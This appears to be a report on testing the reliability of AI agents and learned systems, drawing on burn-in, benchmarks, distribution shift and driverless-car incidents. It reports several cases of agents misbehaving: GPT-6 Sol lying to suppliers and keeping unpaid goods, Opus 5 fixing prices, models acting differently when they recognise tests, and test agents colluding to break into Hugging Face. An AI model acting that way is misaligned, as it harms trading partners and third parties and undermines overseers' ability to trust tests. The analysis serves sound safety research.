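| Failure | The unit stops working properly | A wrong result, or a right one reached in an unacceptable way |
| Repair | Replacing a part | Retraining, new rules, narrower permissions |
| What makes old evidence expire | A new design or manufacturing process | A change to the model, its tools or the documents it searches |

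The definition of failure changes the most. Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure if the refund agent paid the right amount without checking who the customer is. They would count it as reliable behaviour if the agent passed a case to a person when it couldn't support a decision.

Using one agent to check another may help less than it seems to. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. If two agents miss exactly the same errors, the second adds no protection, just as the identical control units on the Boeing 787 could not protect against a fault they all shared.

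If an agent keeps notes between tasks, its later behaviour depends on them, so copies that start out identical can become different in use. After a burn-in, the developer can ship the agent with its notes, including any errors in them, or erase the notes and ship an agent in a different state from the one that finished the test. Erasing the notes could also hide a fault that appears only after weeks of notes have built up.

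Above all, engineers lack field data. Registries of agent incidents can help them identify why agents fail, but not how often, because nobody records how many tasks went well. Pan and colleagues want a public record that lists each failure along with the amount of use, as California's mileage reports do for driverless cars.

### Does an agent do the same task the same way twice?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, and ran each task five times. To measure whether a model consistently succeeds or fails at the same task, they calculated

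C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeded at a task. A task contributes 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. With only five runs, a model that succeeded purely by the toss of a coin would still score 0.2 on average.

This measure matters for burn-in because consistent failures are easy to screen out. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks in a trial. If it always succeeds at the same 60, the company can assign it those tasks and leave the other 40 to people. If it instead has a 60 percent chance of success at every task, the trial doesn't show which tasks to assign it, and the agent will succeed at only about 36 of those 60 next time.

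Consistency was low for all 15 models. Newer models were much more capable but only slightly more reliable overall, with moderate gains in reliability on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the research tasks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

They had turned off the random choice of words where the model's provider allowed it. Results could still vary because busy servers can carry out the arithmetic in slightly different ways. Repeating the same input therefore reveals more about an agent than about an ordinary program that always gives the same answer.

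The study covered only two sets of tasks, with one set of supporting software for each, and another set-up might give more consistent results. It also left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly looks unreliable.

### A year of running a vending machine

Some failures appear only in long runs. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each task is simple, but the agent had to keep doing them for up to 2,000 messages.

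The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Many of these runs failed after a trivial mistake about a delivery. The agent knew the expected date and tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods arrived later in the day. A person who saw the resulting error would have waited or checked again, but the agents often settled on a wrong explanation and kept acting on it. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

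This looks like software ageing, so Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their working memory, which held the last 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text), had filled up. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its own filled. Across nine models, the correlation between when memory filled and when sales stopped was only 0.17. Nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate link, but engineers couldn't predict these failures by plotting memory use, as they could with a memory leak.

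Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The best agents now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of decline. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

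A newer model isn't always better at such a long job. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, compared with $11,182 for the older Opus 5. The difference may be partly chance, since the leaderboard lists Opus 5's result as plus or minus $2,094. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537.

Six runs are also too few to rule out a rare disaster. If none of the six ends in bankruptcy, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of bankruptcy is still 39 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a bankruptcy. At Andon Labs' prices, those runs would cost about $31,000 for GPT-6 Sol and $243,000 for Astra.

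Serious misconduct may also not show in the final balance. GPT-6 Sol made false claims to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, such a run contains failures however much money it makes. Misconduct also changed between versions, so a developer can't assume that a new model will behave like the one it replaces. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games against other agents, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times but never took part.

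Other researchers have built long tests around online shops and a supermarket, according to *AutoVend* (2026). Some of these tests trace gains and losses to particular actions, because it is hard to tell from the final result why an agent succeeded or failed.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes counted as the time a skilled person would need. In this model, a long task is like a chain of steps, any of which can ruin the result.

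Ord used data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR times people on a range of tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success on tasks of different lengths, and reads off the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This length is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, H. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/H).

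The 80 percent horizon is the length at which S(t) is 0.8, so it should be

t = H · ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32·H.

If this constant rate also applied within each run, burning in an agent would be as useless as burning in hardware with a constant failure rate.

METR originally measured a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would give a ratio of 0.32 and an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes. The agent would then have failed only 6 percent of 27-minute tasks instead of 20 percent. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came closer to Ord's prediction, with horizons of about an hour and about 15 minutes.

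Opus 4.5's failure rate per minute is therefore lower on long tasks than on short ones. To fit both of the model's horizons, a Weibull distribution would need a shape parameter of about 0.48, close to the 0.5 that described early integrated circuits.

A mix of easy and hard tasks could explain this, just as a mix of weak and strong units explains a falling failure rate in hardware. Suppose a quarter of tasks of every length are hard for the agent, with a 50 percent horizon of 16 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a horizon of 8 hours 14 minutes. Even with a constant failure rate in each group, the agent's overall success rate would be 80 percent at 27 minutes and 50 percent at 4 hours 49 minutes.

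That isn't strong evidence for the mixture, because the mixture has three adjustable numbers and only two results to match. METR's horizons also come from a fitted curve, whose shape affects the ratio. Running the same tasks repeatedly would be a better test. The mixture predicts that the agent will almost always fail at a quarter of the tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and succeed about two-thirds of the time at the rest. With many runs, the consistency score would then be about 0.33. If the agent had the same 50 percent chance at every task, the score would be close to 0.

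Rabanser and colleagues found low scores, which suggests that chance within each task matters a lot. But they used different tasks and didn't sort them by how long each would take a person, so their results can't settle the question.

Whatever the explanation, the horizons don't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it runs, because they compare short tasks with long ones, not earlier and later hours of the same run. Reading them as the history of one run would repeat the mistake of reading pooled data from many airplanes as the history of one airplane. To measure how the risk of failure changes within a run, researchers would have to record when each run went wrong. In the original vending-machine test, agents tended to get worse over time.

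### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in a test

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions and gets no dangerous answers. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3 percent of answers could still be dangerous, or 3,000 a day for a service that answers a million questions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to get more information from a small test.

Researchers estimate how likely each question is to produce the dangerous answer, even if it didn't do so in the test. In some cases, they can calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words. They then extend the trend among the highest-probability questions to a larger number of questions. Chipmakers similarly measure how far a chip's readings have drifted during burn-in, because a chip can pass and still be close to failing.

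Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 questions has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. In a sample of only 100 questions, the developer would expect the riskiest to be about as risky as the tenth riskiest of 1,000. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 therefore lowers the exponent from 6 to 4, which divides it by 1.5. In the simplest version of the method, each further tenfold increase in the number of questions divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

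| Number of questions | Forecast for the riskiest question |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, a set of a million questions will probably include one that produces the dangerous answer about 7 percent of the time it is asked.

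Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of undesirable behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The method relies on the trend continuing and on users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers. It is also harder to apply to agents. Calculating a probability for a single answer may take little compute, but for a year of vending-machine decisions the developer may have to repeat the whole run many times.

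### Internal use as a run-in

Before releasing an agent, a company can have its own staff use it for real work, with limited permissions and people monitoring it. This is perhaps the closest equivalent to burn-in for an agent, although its purpose is to find faults common to every copy rather than defects in individual copies. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused a long-running model in limited internal use and later restored it.

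A pause like this lets the company correct a problem before the public is exposed to it. If the company changes the model or its safeguards during the pause, Pan and colleagues would treat the change as a repair and compare the failure rate before and after it.

Suppose 2,000 employees each use an agent for 100 hours without a serious incident. The company can then claim with 95 percent confidence that serious incidents happen less than once in about 67,000 hours. If ten million customers use the agent for an hour a day, there could still be up to 150 serious incidents a day.

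The employees may also differ from the customers. They know the agent's weaknesses and often use it for programming, while customers may ask it to manage their money. A company can partly correct for this by expanding access in stages and starting with tasks that are easy to undo. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a closed pilot, with stricter requirements where nobody reviews the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably at 10 percent of tasks can be a useful assistant if a person checks the results, but not if its actions take effect immediately.

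### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a chip in an oven, an AI model can sometimes behave differently because it is being tested. Models can often distinguish a test from real use, for example because the situation looks artificial. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a forbidden action, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the rate of forbidden actions. But if the agent recognised 90 percent of the runs as tests and behaved differently in them, only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 1 percent. The developer usually doesn't know which runs the agent failed to recognise as tests, or whether there were any. More runs of the same kind would not solve this problem, but more realistic tests might.

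### Tests that cause harm

Realistic tests can be dangerous when the agent has access to real tools. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported further cases the same month in *Investigating Three Real-World Incidents in Our Cybersecurity Evaluations*. Pan and colleagues note that ordinary safeguards were reduced or switched off in tests of this kind. They treat the incidents as reliability failures because the agents operated outside the test's specified conditions.

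The Hugging Face attack also shows why many agents may not count as many independent trials. METR investigated it in August 2026 and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The 3/n rule would be badly wrong for agents that influence each other this way.

Unlike a defective chip in a burn-in oven, which usually damages only itself, a defective agent can harm people outside the test. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend running such tests in isolated systems that block all network connections except approved ones and include a shutdown mechanism the agent can't disable. These precautions seem clearly worth taking, but they may make the test less like real use and easier for the model to recognise, so the developer may learn less from it.

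## Why can a system pass every test and fail in new conditions?

Passing a test is evidence that a system works in the conditions the test covered. To infer that it will work in other conditions, engineers need a theory that connects those conditions to the tested ones, and they don't have a reliable one for learned systems such as neural networks. A learned system can therefore pass every test and still fail the first time it runs in conditions the tests didn't cover.

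Suppose a delivery robot completes 10,000 trips in dry weather without falling over. To conclude that it is safe in the rain, its maker has to assume that rain doesn't affect its balance. Dry trips provide no evidence for that assumption, however many the robot completes.

Chip manufacturers extrapolate in a similar way when they treat a week in a hot oven as evidence about months of ordinary use, but they can justify it with the Arrhenius formula.

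The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains why machine learning systems are harder to test comprehensively. If a system has very many possible states, engineers can test it comprehensively only if they can describe how its performance varies with conditions, which lets them estimate its performance between and beyond the tested points. Machine learning has no underlying theory that supports such estimates, and a small change in the input can change the output chaotically.

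As with ordinary software, a system can fail even in conditions between those it was tested in. For example, a program that recognises pedestrians at noon and at midnight may still miss one at dusk.

### How much do rare conditions matter?

Suppose a system fails once in a million uses under the conditions its developers tested. Suppose also that 0.1 percent of its uses in service involve new conditions, and that it fails in 10 percent of those. A million uses then include 1,000 in new conditions, which produce 100 failures, and the rest produce about one. The system fails about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as it did under the tested conditions.

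More work on the familiar conditions would hardly help. Cutting the failure rate there to one in a billion would lower the total only from 101 to 100 failures per million uses. Halving either the share of novel uses or the chance of failure in each one would lower the total to about 51.

Testing in real use can expose the system to novel conditions, but it can also miss them. If a particular case turns up once in 10,000 trials on average, the chance that a test of 10,000 trials doesn't include it is

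(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

The test therefore misses the case 37 percent of the time. To reduce that to 5 percent, the developers would need about 30,000 trials.

A system can also pass every test and then fail because there are many kinds of rare event and testing includes only a few of them. Suppose a driverless car could encounter 1,000 kinds of strange event, such as a mattress on the motorway or a horse in a bus lane, each occurring once in a million trips. Together they would affect 0.1 percent of trips. A test of 10,000 trips would include about ten of these events, so about 990 kinds would still be untested when the car entered service.

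### Estimating how much the tests have missed

Developers can estimate how often a system will meet something new without knowing what it will be. They sort the trials so far into types and count the types that occurred exactly once. If there are N₁ such types in N trials, then

chance that the next trial is of a new type ≈ N₁/N.

The statistician I. J. Good published this formula in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so it became known as the Good–Turing estimate.

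To see why it works, we can shuffle the records of all N trials and look at the last one. Its type is new only if it appears nowhere else in the records. This is true of N₁ records, so the chance that the last one has a new type is N₁/N. The next real trial has nearly the same chance of having a new type if it comes from the same mix of conditions.

In the example with 1,000 strange events, a test of 10,000 trips would include about ten of those events, each occurring once. The estimate is then 10/10,000, or 0.1 percent, which is about right. It is only a rough guide, because the count could easily have been 6 or 14 by chance.

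The result depends on how the developers sort the trials. If they count all pedestrians as one type, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume doesn't count as new. If they count every distinct camera image as a type, everything is new and the estimate is 100 percent. They need to sort trials by the conditions that affect the system, but for a learned system they may not know which conditions those are.

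The estimate also fails when the world changes. A developer can't learn about electric scooters from records made before the city had them. Clustered events cause a different problem. One power cut can darken thousands of traffic signals in an evening, so "dark signal" would not count as a type that occurred once, even though the developers had seen only one power cut. They would do better to count the power cut as a single trial.

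If developers know how conditions in use differ from those in the test, they can correct for the difference by giving some results more weight. But Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that established corrections deal only with differences developers can observe. If a test recorded the time of day but not the weather, giving more weight to night-time results wouldn't correct for too little rain during the test. Lin and colleagues instead calculate limits on how badly a language model could perform, based on how much the unrecorded factors might matter.

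### Passing the same test for different reasons

A neural network can score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photos in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A network trained on them may label any animal on grass a cow. If the test photos come from the same collection, the network will pass.

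Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella give a similar example in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), in which an agent seems to have learned to reach a goal square but has really learned to reach a green one. They warn that a test-set score can make people overconfident, because relying on it assumes that most future data will resemble past data.

Sometimes the training data reward a shortcut, so any network trained on them is likely to learn it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, called underspecification, in which several patterns fit the training data equally well and the one a network learns can depend on chance.

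In one experiment, researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photos, changing only the random numbers used in training. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photos and on heavily altered ones.

| Test photos | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
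| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photos, but their scores on pixelated ones varied more than ten times as much. A network's score on ordinary photos poorly predicted its score on altered ones, and its score on one kind of alteration poorly predicted its score on another.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the whole difference.

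Copies of a finished network are identical, but separately trained networks can differ, like units from a production line. A developer could therefore screen networks much as burn-in screens units, by training ten, testing each under stress and releasing the best one. This would cover only the stresses in the test, because doing well under one doesn't reliably predict doing well under another.

Retraining produces a different network, so an update may handle unusual conditions worse than the old version even if both get the same score on ordinary tests. Variation between training runs can also mislead researchers who compare models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows that, in medical imaging, this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

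### When an ordinary test does predict performance elsewhere

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found much more regularity. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on data from a different source. For many such changes, the models lay close to the line

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

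Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and a and b depend on the change in the data. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains.

| Change in the data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| New photos of the same ten kinds of object | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| New photos for a large image test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
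| Wildlife cameras in new places, models with earlier training on other photos | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models without it | 63 | 0.536 |

This is good evidence that improving a model's accuracy in ordinary conditions often improves its accuracy in new ones. But the drop in accuracy between the two can be large even when it is predictable. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model in which a change in conditions weakens the useful signal or adds noise. If the signal falls to 0.7 of its former strength and the noise stays the same, a is 0.7 and b is about zero. The resulting error rates are as follows.

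| Error rate in the ordinary test | Error rate in new conditions | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2,300 | 440 times |

More accurate models still make fewer errors in new conditions, but their test results understate those errors by a larger factor. The error rates in the last row are far outside the range in the experiments, so the row only illustrates how misleading a very good test result could be.

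For some changes in conditions, there is no linear relationship between a system's accuracy in familiar conditions and its accuracy in new ones. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue images. Among models that were 95 percent accurate at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is what guessing would give, to 95 percent. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently.

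The results of Miller and D'Amour can be reconciled because they compared different ranges of models. Miller's lines cover models from very simple methods to large networks, so a difference of two or three points hardly affects the fit. D'Amour compared networks with almost the same ordinary score, for which the line predicts almost no difference. A developer can therefore often expect a model with a much higher ordinary score to do better in new conditions too, but needs a stress test to choose between two models with the same ordinary score.

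Later work has found more exceptions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make models with better ordinary test scores do worse in new conditions. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found the same pattern in subsets of widely used tests, some containing more than half of a test's examples. Because they searched for these subsets, some could be due to chance, but the examples in each one shared recognisable features.

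*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers an explanation: most of the leading tests under changed conditions don't include the changes that make shortcuts fail. In the animal example, the shortcut would still work on a new collection of photos of cows on grass. A photo of a cow on a beach would be a better test.

Recent studies of language models have mixed results. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious requests. When the test data came from the same collections of text as the training data, one classifier ranked a random malicious request above a random harmless one 99.7 percent of the time. On collections it had never seen, it did so 91.2 percent of the time, which means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose about 29-fold.

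Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that AI agents that use a scientific paper's code to reproduce its results still scored high on papers from new fields. The agents had scored high on tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. On a new set of tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, twelve versions of the agent scored between 84 and 100 percent.

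The result is encouraging, but there were only 19 tasks, and their structure stayed the same. An agent that completed all 19 could still have a failure rate as high as about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Does performance fall off suddenly or gradually?

People often call AI brittle, meaning it works well within some limits and fails outside them. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, disputed both parts of this description.

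Lohn argued that AI was far less reliable than safety-critical equipment even under familiar conditions. A system that checks ten images a second would need to classify 99.999997 percent of them correctly to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours. The best image classifiers at the time got more than 1 percent of images wrong. A larger system can tolerate some wrong classifications, for example by combining a camera with radar, but only if the two don't tend to fail together.

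Lohn also argued that performance usually declines gradually as conditions become less familiar. He altered 1,000 photos in ten ways, such as blurring or darkening them, at ten levels of severity, and tested five neural networks on the altered photos. Accuracy often fell gradually, though at different speeds. Many small obstructions, like falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large obstruction covering the same area.

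If 1 percent more of the photos fail at each level, average accuracy falls smoothly, even though the system goes from right to wrong on each photo in one step. Lohn's results are therefore compatible with the Department of Defense's warning about chaotic changes. Testers may be able to estimate how often a system will fail in moderate fog, but not predict which pedestrian it will miss.

Lohn concluded that testers should measure performance outside the training distribution, the range and mix of conditions in the training data. He suggested grouping conditions by how far they are from that distribution, then estimating how often each group will occur and how often the system will fail in it. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work.

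| Conditions | Share of uses | Chance of failure | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| Very unfamiliar | 0.09% | 1 in 20 | 45 |
| Extremely unfamiliar | 0.01% | 1 in 2 | 50 |

In this example, the least familiar 0.1 percent of uses causes more than 80 percent of the failures. Testers could stage these conditions to measure the chance of failure in them, but they would have less evidence about how often the conditions occur. If the share in the last row were three times as large, the total would rise from 114 to 214 failures per million.

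### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA the following month, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic can be a sensible response to a side impact, but this car should have stayed where it was.

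Cruise's car could have passed separate tests of pulling over after a minor crash and braking for a pedestrian. The dangerous case combined a second vehicle, a person under the car and a wrong classification. Cruise estimated that, without a correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a 5-million-mile test would have had a 61 to 95 percent chance of missing such an event.

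### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Many traffic signals went dark. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. In a blog post a few days later, it explained that its cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that some had to wait.

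Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute from cars and normally get five. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the queue at first grows by about 60 cars a minute. Testing one car at one dark signal could not reveal this problem. The new condition was a large fleet meeting thousands of dark signals at the same time.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. They worked well for a small fleet but later caused delays, and after the power cut Waymo said it was adapting them to its current scale.

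### Narrowing the operating envelope

The simplest remedy is to use the system only in conditions where it has proved reliable. Lohn's example is limiting driverless cars to sunny, dry regions. Avoiding 90 percent of the novel uses would reduce the failures in the earlier example from 101 per million uses to about 11.

Limiting a system to the conditions it was tested in works best when the operator can predict the new conditions, such as snow or an unfamiliar city. But a power cut can happen on streets where a self-driving car has driven every day for years. Tighter limits also make the system less useful, so companies have a reason to loosen them before they have evidence from the new conditions.

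The operator also has to notice when conditions go outside the tested range. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of novel cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar ones. In a million uses with 1,000 novel cases, it raises 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. About 91 percent of the alarms are false, so staff may start to ignore them.

Asking the system how confident it is may not help. Nadgir and colleagues repeatedly ran five agents that averaged a 93 percent success rate but a reported confidence of 32 percent. No agent's confidence ratings distinguished its successes from its failures better than random guessing.

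### Deliberate stress tests

Developers can also create unusual conditions before release, and D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first is to compare results for different groups, such as patients with different skin types. The second is to test on data from a new source, such as another camera. The third is to change one detail of an input and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. For example, an agent that approves a refund should still approve it when only the customer's name is changed.

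These tests can expose shortcuts that an ordinary test would miss, and they cost much less than waiting for the same conditions to occur by chance. However, they cover only the conditions developers think of, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Training on the failures the tests reveal can help, but Lohn warns that improving performance under one kind of change can make it worse under another.

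### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a separate monitor limits or replaces a system's actions during operation. Engineers can use it to enforce a simple safety rule even when they can't predict everything a learned system will do.

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with staged ground testing in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. They used a neural network to choose where a small satellite should point its sensor, which had to follow a moving target direction while staying at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

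The engineers ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation. They then ran ten tests with the satellite's processor connected to a more detailed simulation, and eight more that also included the hardware that controls its orientation. Connecting the processor revealed a calculation error and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between movements. Because the network's decisions affected what the simulated satellite did next, the tests could expose problems that tests on recorded data would have missed.

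The network worked in orbit much as it had on the ground. When the Sun came too close to the target direction, it turned the sensor away, even though this increased the pointing error. The engineers compared the simulation with the flight afterward, using the satellite's actual starting position, so the comparison shows how accurate the simulation was rather than how well they could have predicted the flight. Eight hardware tests are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all eight succeeded, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 31 percent.

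Hobbs and colleagues describe two kinds of protection. A watchdog uses activity inside the neural network to predict whether the network will perform well, and also estimates how unusual the current situation is. When they applied a watchdog to the flight data, the performance it predicted began to worsen at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. Six minutes of warning could be very useful, but the watchdog's score showed that the situation resembled its training data, so the flight didn't test whether it would work in novel conditions.

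The other protection is a guardrail, which checks each command before the satellite carries it out. It can change an unsafe command slightly, or switch to a simpler controller that engineers trust. A rule such as "keep the sensor 45 degrees from the Sun" doesn't depend on the neural network's training data, so it can still apply in conditions the data didn't cover. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail's results for future work, so their paper doesn't show that it worked in orbit.

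A guardrail works only if engineers know which danger to guard against, the sensors measure it correctly, and there is a safe alternative. Lohn points out that a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger when it meets something unfamiliar, so it has to keep driving or find somewhere safe to stop.

A system's fallback response to a problem can also cause harm. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to clear the road after a crash, and Waymo's cars blocked streets while waiting for confirmation. Engineers therefore need to test each fallback in the conditions that would trigger it, including when many systems use it at once.

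### Staged release and monitoring

Staged release, in which a company starts small and expands gradually, limits the harm from unforeseen failures. Lohn considers it better suited to driverless cars than to nuclear power plants, where a single failure could cause a disaster over a wide area.

A small first stage finds common problems quickly but may miss rare ones. Suppose a dangerous combination of conditions occurs once in 10 million miles and each car drives 200 miles a day. A fleet of 100 cars would encounter it about once every 500 days, and a fleet of 10,000 about once every five days. If the company expands after three uneventful months, it will probably first encounter the combination with a much larger fleet.

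Some problems, such as the surge of requests during the power cut, appear only at scale. Companies can prepare by simulating thousands of requests at once, but they also need to be able to pause the service or restrict it to certain areas. Each time they expand the fleet, they should check whether the remote staff, communication links and fallbacks can cope with an event that affects all of it.

The Department of Defense recommends continuing to test and assess systems after fielding. For example, developers could track the Good–Turing estimate from month to month and investigate if new types of event become more common. They could also record close calls and requests for help, which can reveal problems before a serious failure hurts somebody.

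Fixing a problem often means retraining the system, so developers need to repeat the stress tests on the new version and release it in stages again.
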